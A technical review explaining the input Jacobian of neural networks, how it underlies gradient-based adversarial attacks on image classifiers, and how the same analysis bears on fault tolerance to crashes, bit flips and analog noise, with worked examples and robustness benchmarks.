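# The input Jacobian, adversarial examples and the fault tolerance of neural networks

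## Networks, derivatives, attacks and faults: the background

The input Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. At a given input, it shows how fast each output changes as each input value changes. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning use it to find small alterations to an image or a file that cause a classifier to make a mistake. Researchers who study unreliable hardware use it to estimate how much an output changes when parts of the network break. Researchers disagree about whether resistance to attacks and tolerance of breakage are the same property. An engineer who hardens a network against attacks needs to know whether the same work also protects it on a failing chip or makes it more fragile there.

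### Networks and their derivatives

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, the activation function. The units that do this are neurons, and the numbers they send on are activations. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin (2019), in *Fatal Brain Damage*, write layer l as

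yₗ = φ(Wₗ yₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

where W holds the weights, b is a list of constants called biases, φ is the activation function and y₀ is the input x. The last layer leaves out φ. Training sets the weights and biases. After that they stay fixed, and the network is simply a function of x. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, s), which passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

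The following example network has three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network puts an input in class A when y is positive and in class B otherwise. At x = (1, 1, 0.5) the first sum is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the second is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Both are positive, so h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0.5. Then y = 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which puts the input in class A.

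The chain rule gives the derivatives, working back from the output. The output changes by 1 for each unit of h₁ and by −2 for each unit of h₂. Both neurons have positive sums, so each passes on a change in its sum at slope 1 (a neuron with a negative sum would have slope 0 and pass on nothing). The first sum changes with the three inputs at rates (2, −1, 1) and the second at rates (1, 1, −3). Multiplying along each path and adding the two paths gives

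∂y/∂x₁ = 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0

∂y/∂x₂ = 1 × (−1) − 2 × 1 = −3

∂y/∂x₃ = 1 × 1 − 2 × (−3) = 7

The input gradient at this point is therefore (0, −3, 7). The first entry is zero because raising x₁ raises the outputs of both hidden neurons, and their effects on y cancel exactly. The network does use x₁, even though the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is zero here.

With a single output, the input Jacobian has one row, the input gradient. A classifier usually has one output per class, so for 32 × 32 colour images and ten classes the Jacobian has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. For any network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian is the product W₂D₁W₁, where D₁ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each hidden neuron. Every further layer adds another W and another D. The slopes depend on the input, so the Jacobian does too. In the example network, the second sum is −1 at x = (1, 1, 1), so h₂ switches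 off and the gradient becomes (2, −1, 1).

Training also uses derivatives, but of the error with respect to the weights. The input Jacobian contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation can compute both.

### The first-order approximation

The Jacobian is useful because it turns a complicated function into a simple one, at least nearby. If δ is a small change to the input, then

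y(x + δ) ≈ y(x) + Jδ

This is the first-order approximation. For the example network it is y ≈ 0.5 − 3δ₂ + 7δ₃. Lowering the third input by 0.01 should lower y by 0.07, to 0.43, and a direct calculation gives 0.43. The match is exact because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off.

The approximation can fail for larger changes. If the third input rises from 0.5 to 1, the approximation predicts y = 4, but the true value is 2 because h₂ reaches zero when x₃ is two thirds and stays there. The range over which the approximation holds depends on the network and the input, and it can't be determined from the Jacobian alone. Much of the disagreement about what a small Jacobian guarantees stems from this limitation.

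### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a measure, and the literature uses three norms:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

For δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 0.3, about 0.17 and 0.1. The gaps between them grow with the number of inputs. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.1, but the ℓ2 norm is 2.8 and the ℓ1 norm is 78.4. A statement that a network withstands changes "of size 0.1" therefore means little unless the norm is given. The same norms can be applied to the gradient. For the gradient (0, −3, 7), they are 10, about 7.6 and 7.

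### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples as inputs that are similar to the original sample, for instance by some distance metric, and that change the model's predictions to ones the attacker chooses. It classes the attacks that produce them as evasion attacks, which happen when the trained model is in use. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Adversarial robustness means that the network still gives the right answer under the worst change within that budget.

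The modern study of adversarial examples in neural networks dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change of smallest ℓ2 norm that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent on a classifier's score, with a limit on distance from the original input, to evade detectors of malicious PDF files. They derived the gradient for a network with one hidden layer using the chain-rule calculation above, with smooth sigmoid neurons in place of ReLUs.

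The study of attacks on learned classifiers in general predates both papers. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, argue that it is wrong to date the field to 2014, and trace it to work from 2004 on spam filters. Those filters were linear, and a few well-chosen changes of wording got a message past them while leaving it readable. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so an attacker who knows the weights knows which words matter most.

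### Fault tolerance

Fault tolerance means keeping the output close to the correct one when parts of the network, or of its input, fail. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) requires the outputs of the intact and faulty networks to differ by no more than a set amount for every input in the data. This requirement limits the change in the output, unlike an attacker's budget, which limits the change in the input.

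Fault tolerance was an early motive for studying neural networks. According to El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin, early researchers often listed it among the attractions of neural networks, arguing that they degrade gracefully, losing a little accuracy with each lost neuron. This argument goes back to Frank Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, likewise describe fault tolerance as the original reason for choosing neural networks where safety or performance is critical. Until the late 1990s engineers expected to build networks directly as circuits, where a single neuron could fail by itself. *Fatal Brain Damage* also traces dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, to this interest in fault tolerance. Dropout is now best known as a way to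 stop a network from memorising its training data, but on this account its first purpose was to make networks survive the loss of neurons.

Interest in fault tolerance then faded as networks became software on ordinary computers, which fail as a whole rather than one neuron at a time. It has partly returned with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits physically implement the neurons. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a chip with 150 neurons on a satellite, expected to lose up to 50 of them to solar radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50 neurons out of 150, and each would need testing on every possible input. This makes it appealing to have a formula that estimates the damage from the weights or the derivatives.

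El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) point out in *When Neurons Fail* that a network with the minimum number of neurons for its task cannot lose even one and still perform it. Fault tolerance comes from extra neurons, which designers nearly always include because nobody knows the minimum.

### Kinds of fault and where they come from

A **crash fault** is a neuron, weight or input value that becomes zero. Hardware papers call this stuck-at-zero. In the example network at x = (1, 1, 0.5), a crash of h₂ raises y from 0.5 to 1.5 and does not change the class, while a crash of h₁ lowers y to −1 and changes the class to B. The crash error is the resulting change in the output, here +1 for h₂ and −1.5 for h₁.

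A component with a **Byzantine fault** may send any value within its bounds, including the most harmful one. The name comes from distributed computing. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network tolerates even one faulty neuron that can send arbitrarily large values. If h₂ can instead send at most 2, the worst it can do at this input is lower y to 1.5 − 2 × 2 = −2.5.

A **bit flip** changes one binary digit of a stored or computed number, and the damage depends on which digit changes. For example, the weight 2 on x₁ in the first neuron is 00000010 as a signed 8-bit integer. Flipping the last bit makes the weight 3 and changes y to 1.5. Flipping the first bit, which carries the sign, makes the weight −126, so h₁ becomes 0 and y becomes −1.

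*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) lists the natural causes of such bit flips in small devices: radiation, voltage fluctuations, circuits running too fast for a low supply voltage, heat and ageing. An attacker can also cause them, for example with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that radiation is a comparatively rare cause of undetected errors on the ground. In large computing clusters, worn components and manufacturing defects are an increasing concern. Error-correcting memory helps. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit and detects two, but it does not reliably protect against three or more, or protect at all against mistakes made during the calculation itself.

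The number format also affects which bits do the most harm when flipped. Debnath and colleagues report that in fixed-point numbers these are the sign bit and the other high-order bits. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a small language model during training, using a floating-point format. They found that only flips in the exponent bits, which set a number's scale, had a measurable effect, and that flipping the sign bit made no noticeable difference.

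**Analog noise** arises in chips that store weights as physical quantities and compute with them. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) lists several sources: rounding, imprecision when the chip first writes the weights and each time it reads them, noise in the surrounding circuits, and slow drift. The individual errors are usually small. If the weight −3 in the example network is read as −2.9, h₂ becomes 0.55 and y falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

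These categories are idealisations, and recent measurements give some idea of how well they fit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects at the level of individual logic gates in a data-centre GPU, the type of processor that trains and runs large models. They studied silent data corruption, meaning wrong results that the hardware does not flag, which occurred every week or two in Google's Gemini training runs. Of some 600 million corrupted values in the simulation, 50.68% had become zero, 48.31% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and only about 1% were infinities or the "not a number" code that software checks look for.

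So the crash fault is a fair description of about half the corrupted values, though this is partly because the output memory started out as zeros and a defect in the control logic often kept them from being overwritten. The single bit flip, a standard assumption in simulations, is a less accurate description, since it accounted for less than 40% of bit-flip events.

The assumption of independent failures fits worst. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui let each neuron fail independently, and the formulas for the crash error average over independent crashes. In the simulated GPU, however, errors fell in regular patterns across memory, and a single defect in the control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of a whole processing block. A formula for scattered, independent crashes may suit a neuromorphic chip in orbit much better than a GPU in a data centre.

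### Three answers

Researchers have described the relationship between tolerance of such faults and adversarial robustness in three ways. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin treat them as aspects of one property, because the input Jacobian governs both. Duddu and colleagues find that they conflict, because adversarial training (training a network on freshly attacked inputs) lowered fault tolerance in their experiments. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when faults set weights to zero. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* presents hardware imperfections as protection, because an analog chip's random noise makes attacks on it less effective.

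## How the input Jacobian gives an attacker a direction

An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute the input gradient in one backward pass. To first order, this gradient determines which small change does the most harm. In the example network at x = (1, 1, 0.5), the output y is 0.5 and the input is in class A. The attacker wants to push y below zero without changing the input by more than ε. A change δ moves y by about g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃, where g = (0, −3, 7) is the gradient, so the attacker chooses the δ within this limit that makes the sum most negative.

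### The best change under a budget

The solution depends on the norm that measures the budget.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input value can change independently by up to ε. The attacker changes each one by the full ε in the direction that lowers y, which gives δ = −ε sign(g). Each term of the sum is then −ε|gᵢ|, so y falls by ε‖g‖₁.

An ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line length of the change δ to ε. Since g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g and δ, it is most negative when δ has length ε and points directly away from g. That gives δ = −εg/‖g‖₂, which lowers y by ε‖g‖₂.

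An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε. Each unit of change to input i can lower y by |gᵢ|, so the attacker changes only the input with the largest absolute derivative, and y falls by ε‖g‖∞.

In each case the gain is ε times the norm of the gradient, using the dual of the norm that measures the budget. For an ℓp budget the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 pairs with itself. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general result that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the training loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient.

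For the example network and a budget of 0.1, the three attacks come out as follows.

| Budget of 0.1 in | Best change δ | Fall in y | New y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0, 0.1, −0.1) | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| ℓ2 | (0, 0.039, −0.092) | 0.76 | −0.26 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, −0.1) | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The ℓ∞ attack changes the input to (1, 1.1, 0.4). Then h₁ = 2 − 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.3 and h₂ = 1 + 1.1 − 1.2 = 0.9, so y = 1.3 − 1.8 = −0.5 and the network puts the input in class B. The first-order prediction is exact because no change within the budget pushes either neuron's sum below zero. The attack leaves x₁ unchanged because the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is zero. The attacker chooses the signs of the other two changes so that both lower y, whereas the effects of changes with random signs would often partly cancel.

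### From one output to many

When a classifier has several outputs, attackers usually work with the gradient of the training loss. The network converts its outputs z into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Applying the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Σ pₖ (Jₖ − J_c), summed over the wrong classes k

where Jₖ is row k of the input Jacobian. The loss gradient is thus a weighted sum of differences between Jacobian rows, and the most probable wrong class carries the largest weight.

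The example network fits this form if y is the score for class A and the score for class B is fixed at 0. At the original input the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the loss gradient is 0.38 × (0, 3, −7). The input changes that raise the loss therefore have the same signs as those that lower y. The formula predicts that the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by 0.38, but the true rise is 0.5, because the loss is curved even where the network is linear. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the weights pₖ are all close to zero, and the loss gradient can nearly vanish while the Jacobian stays large. This is one way gradient masking arises.

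### How far away the decision boundary is

The same algebra, turned round, gives the smallest change that alters the class. Let the margin over a wrong class k be z_c − zₖ. A change of size ε can close at most ε times the dual norm of J_c − Jₖ, so the distance to the nearest boundary is roughly

distance ≈ minₖ (z_c − zₖ) / ‖J_c − Jₖ‖

with the dual norm in the denominator. The nearest wrong class is not always the runner-up. A class with a lower score can be closer if the difference in gradients is larger.

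In the example network, the margin is 0.5 and the gradient difference is (0, −3, 7). The boundary is therefore 0.05 away in ℓ∞ (0.5/10), about 0.066 in ℓ2 (0.5/7.6) and about 0.071 in ℓ1 (0.5/7).

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) use this local linear model to find which classifier would be hardest to attack. They define local robustness as the size of the smallest change to the input, in ℓ2 norm, that alters the class given by the linear approximation. A network with a zero Jacobian would be trivially robust because it gives the same answer everywhere, so they rule it out with a constraint on the row differences J_c − Jₖ. They prove that, under this constraint, local robustness is greatest for a classifier in which every row of the Jacobian at a training point is a multiple of that point.

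By this formula, the distance to the boundary depends on the size of the Jacobian relative to the margin. Halving the output weights of the example network halves the gradient to (0, −1.5, 3.5), but it also halves the margin to 0.25, so the ℓ∞ distance is still 0.05. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise note that rescaling all the weights leaves the classification decisions unchanged but alters the loss, and with it the measured damage.

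### From one step to many

Szegedy and colleagues had found their adversarial examples in 2013 with a slow numerical search for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with the ℓ∞ solution above, applied to the loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL)

They named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backward pass, and for a linear two-class classifier it finds the exact worst case within the budget. Their tests used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and changed each pixel by up to ε = 0.25. A classifier with no hidden layer misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits easily, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or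 blank paper. In the example they showed from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing pixels by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image file changed a network's answer.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used the whole Jacobian, which they called the forward derivative, to make a network assign an image to a class of the attacker's choice. Their method changes a few pixels by a lot, unlike the sign method, which changes every pixel slightly. For each pixel, the Jacobian gives a, the derivative of the target class's output, and b, the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. If brightening the pixel would lower the target's output (a < 0) or raise the sum of the others (b > 0), the pixel scores zero. Otherwise it scores a × |b|. The attacker changes the highest-scoring pixel, recomputes the Jacobian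 and repeats until the class changes or the number of altered pixels reaches a set limit.

Few single pixels passed this test, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails by itself, but their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, pass easily. On MNIST, the attack made the network output the chosen class 97.10% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Each altered digit took less than a second to make.

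Both methods rely on a local picture of the network, but the sign method consults it only once. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for taking many smaller steps. Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

x ← Π[x + α sign(∇ₓL)]

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its kind.

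In the example network, a second step lets an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raise y further than one step does. The first sign step goes from (1, 1, 0.5) to (1, 0.7, 0.8), where h₂ has switched off and y = 2.1. The gradient there is (2, −1, 1), so increasing x₁ now raises y. A second step of the same size leads to (1.3, 0.4, 1.1), and projection brings it back to (1.3, 0.7, 0.8), where y = 2.7. This is the highest value within the budget, and a single step could not reach it because the derivative with respect to x₁ was zero at the start.

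Mądry and colleagues also used the attack for training. They wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

minimise over the weights: the average over the data of max L(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack searches for the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the resulting inputs handles the outer minimization. Gradient steps may not find the true inner maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the paper conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better.

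They then trained a network in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven projected steps and 45.8% under twenty. Networks trained against the single-step attack alone did much worse. When the budget was large, these networks learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that attack produces and had no resistance to repeated steps.

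An attacker can also find a useful direction without the network's own Jacobian. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy and applied the results to the original network, its accuracy fell to 64.2%, so the copy's gradients were still useful, though less effective than the network's own.

### How robust the best image classifiers are in 2026

Many published defences failed once someone tried a better attack, so accuracy under attack is informative only if the attack is strong. Most researchers now report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the set as two versions of projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. Square Attack works by trial and error and uses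 no gradients, which helps to reveal weaknesses in networks whose gradients are a poor guide for the other three attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but also accepts lower scores from attacks tailored to a particular defence.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The top entries in mid-2026 are listed below, where CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

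| Test and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the best accuracy under attack has risen by about 29 points from 45.8% in 2017, even though the attacks used to measure it are now stronger. An attacker can still change the answer from right to wrong on about 18% of the test images. For comparison, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe attacks that reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to chance level.

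The ℓ2 result looks much better mainly because the budget is smaller. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 allowed in that row.

Making a network resistant to attack also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each resistant network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the resistant networks were less accurate by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is approximate for about half the networks, because no one had published a figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

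The leaderboard scores are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may miss later progress, but researchers still rely on these networks. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, took 17 of its robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench.

### Why small changes are enough

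The dual-norm formula explains how an attacker exploits a large gradient, but not why trained networks have gradients large enough for an almost invisible change to matter. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity and overfitting.

The argument starts with a single weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. An ℓ∞ change of ε that matches the signs of the weights moves the sum by εmn. The change to each input stays at ε, while the effect on the sum grows with n. If the weights have average size 0.1 and each input changes by one brightness level in 255, the sum moves by about 0.001 with three inputs and by 1.2 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. On this account, modern networks have the same weakness because their designers chose nearly linear parts, such as ReLUs, to make training easier.

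The linear account may also explain why an example made for one network often fools another. If networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should share its weak directions and make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial digits made for a deep network. When a linear classifier also got one of these wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A classifier built from strongly non-linear units agreed only 54.3% of the time.

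*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents a method that divides the straight line between two inputs into the exact pieces on which a network is linear. If the linear explanation of adversarial examples were literally true, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version would lie on the same piece, but they did not. The line between them also crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

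That conclusion holds against the literal version, but not against a looser one. If the slope changes only slightly at each crossing, a line can cross many pieces and the first-order approximation would still predict the damage well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it did. They used several methods to train convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on CIFAR-10. They then attacked the networks with repeated steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of the pixel range in total. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the average size of the loss gradient, regardless of the training method.

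Their budget was about a sixth of the 8/255 used in the leaderboard tests. The linear account is most convincing for very small changes, because the approximation gets worse as the budget grows. Mądry and colleagues found that harmful changes lined up less with the gradient at larger budgets, and some pointed against it.

#### The effect of image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the growth rate from n to √n. Goodfellow's argument holds the average weight m fixed as n grows, but designers start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, to keep signals a steady size from layer to layer. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√n, so the effect of the attack grows as n × 1/√n = √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this rate holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are connected. The proof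 does not cover residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested whether the gradient's ℓ1 norm still grows in proportion to √n after training, where n is the number of inputs. The images were enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and a similar network was trained on each size. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so the theory predicts an ℓ1 norm eight times as large. The measured norms grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became easier to attack, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks rather than the images. Strong adversarial training eventually removed the dependence on size, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat.

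#### Networks that have learned nothing

If networks are vulnerable before training, it should be possible to prove that random networks have adversarial examples. Several researchers had already proved this for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. An earlier proof also covered convolutional networks, but it needed larger changes to the input than necessary and gave no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) improved on both points. It shows that, for a typical input x with n values, a single gradient step of ℓ2 length of order ‖x‖/√n changes the class with probability at least 0.95. For a CIFAR-10 image √n is about 55, so the step is on the order of 1/55 of the input's length, ignoring constants that depend on the network's design. Essentially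 no smaller step could succeed, because shorter steps fail even against a random linear classifier.

Their proof sketch is the margin formula with an allowance for curvature, and it has three parts:

- The output at x is at most some constant a in absolute value.
- The gradient at x has an ℓ2 norm of at least C.
- Within a distance 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient norm therefore stays at or above 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output must cross zero. The full proof shows that one straight step also works.

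The result applies to networks with a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow much from one layer to the next. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would cover it. The larger limitation is that the theorem covers networks with random weights, while the networks people use are trained. Training changes the weights, and adversarial training changes them in a way that makes attacks harder, so the result may not hold after training.

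#### Fragile features in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers a rival explanation based on the data. It argues that images contain patterns that do predict the class but that a small change can erase or reverse. People ignore these patterns, but training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them, and its gradient points towards them.

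The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the small changes must have carried information about the classes.

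Neither account explains all the evidence. Fragile features cannot explain why random networks are vulnerable, or why copying pixels makes trained networks more vulnerable. The arguments from dimension explain the size of the gradient, but not its direction or why a new network can learn anything useful from adversarial changes. A reasonable reading is that the number of inputs makes small changes powerful, and that training then points the gradient towards patterns in the data, some of them fragile. Shared patterns would also help explain why attacks carry over from one network to another.

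## The view that an adversarial input is a fault in the input

Researchers who study fault tolerance can treat adversarial examples as faults in a network's input. The first hidden layer receives numbers from the input just as each later layer receives numbers from the layer before it. If the input counts as layer zero, a pixel with a wrong value is a faulty component, and if an attacker chose that value, the fault is Byzantine. On this view, adversarial robustness is fault tolerance at layer zero, and whatever engineers can prove about errors inside a network should also apply to errors in the input.

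The view developed gradually. In *When Neurons Fail* (2017), El Mhamdi and Guerraoui number the input nodes as layer 0, but only as a convention for a proof about faulty connections. Neither that paper nor its companion from the same year, *On the Robustness of a Neural Network*, mentions adversarial examples. In 2018 Galloway and colleagues proposed treating adversarial examples as external faults, as opposed to internal ones such as dead neurons. *Fatal Brain Damage* (2019) made the layer-zero argument explicit by equating adversarial examples with Byzantine failures of the input, and it credits the idea to the two 2017 papers.

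The term "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle that El Mhamdi retells in the Future of Life Institute's *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), a podcast interview. Three generals must agree by messenger whether to attack a city or retreat, and one of them is corrupt. He promises to attack with the general who favours attacking and to retreat with the one who favours retreating, so the first attacks alone. The standard analysis allows corrupt parties to collude, so it can cover an attacker who coordinates changes to many pixels. El Mhamdi says that he and his colleagues want to treat a major problem of machine-learning reliability as a problem of Byzantine fault tolerance, but his example is poisoned training data rather than altered inputs.

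The attacks in the previous section correspond to two kinds of fault at layer zero. The attack by Papernot and colleagues resembles a few Byzantine components sending arbitrary values within the allowed range of brightness. The fast gradient sign method is more like a chip on which every component is slightly inaccurate.

### How an error grows from layer to layer

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui follow an error through the network one layer at a time. If each of the N neurons in a layer is off by at most λ, and the weights leading out of that layer have absolute value at most w, then each weighted sum in the next layer is off by at most N × w × λ. The activation function is K-Lipschitz, meaning that it multiplies this error by at most K, its steepest slope. For ReLU, K is 1. The same step repeats until the error reaches the output.

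This argument bounds the damage from low-precision arithmetic, among other things. If it starts at layer zero, it also bounds the damage from an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget. The example network has three inputs, a largest first-layer weight of 3, two hidden neurons and a largest output weight of 2. Changing every input by 0.1 can therefore move y by at most 0.1 × (3 × 3) × (2 × 2) = 3.6.

That figure is far too high, because the calculation treats every weight in a layer as if it were as large as the largest one. A matrix norm does better. The ℓ∞ norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and it is the most by which the matrix can enlarge an ℓ∞ change. For a network with L weight matrices and an activation function no steeper than 1,

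‖y(x + δ) − y(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖δ‖

The first hidden neuron of the example network has weights (2, −1, 1), whose absolute values add up to 4, and the second has weights (1, 1, −3), whose absolute values add up to 5. The norm of the first matrix is the larger sum, 5. The output weights (1, −2) give a norm of 3. A change of 0.1 can move y by at most 0.1 × 5 × 3 = 1.5.

The true worst case at x = (1, 1, 0.5) is 1.0, as the gradient calculation showed. The difference of 0.5 has two causes:

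- The bound lets both hidden sums move by 0.5, but the first can move by only 0.4. This accounts for 0.1.
- The bound assumes that one change to the input can be the worst for both neurons at once. To move y as far as possible, the attacker wants the first sum to rise and the second to fall. These aims conflict for x₁, which is why the derivative with respect to it is zero. This accounts for the other 0.4.

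The bound is still useful because it guarantees, without testing any attack, that a region around the input is safe, while the attacks in the previous section can only show that a network is vulnerable. The margin at this input is 0.5, so no ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5/15, or about 0.033, can alter the class. The actual distance to the boundary is 0.05.

The same inequality holds in the ℓ2 norm, where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives this version for any feed-forward network built from linear or convolutional layers and activation functions no steeper than 1.

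### When the bound is tight and when it is loose

In the ℓ2 norm, the bound is almost exact for the example network. The two matrix norms are about 3.42 and 2.24, so a change of length 0.1 can move y by at most 0.765, and the true worst case is 0.762. The two values are close because the first layer stretches most strongly in almost the same direction that the output is most sensitive to. When successive layers do not line up like this, the bound overestimates the largest possible change.

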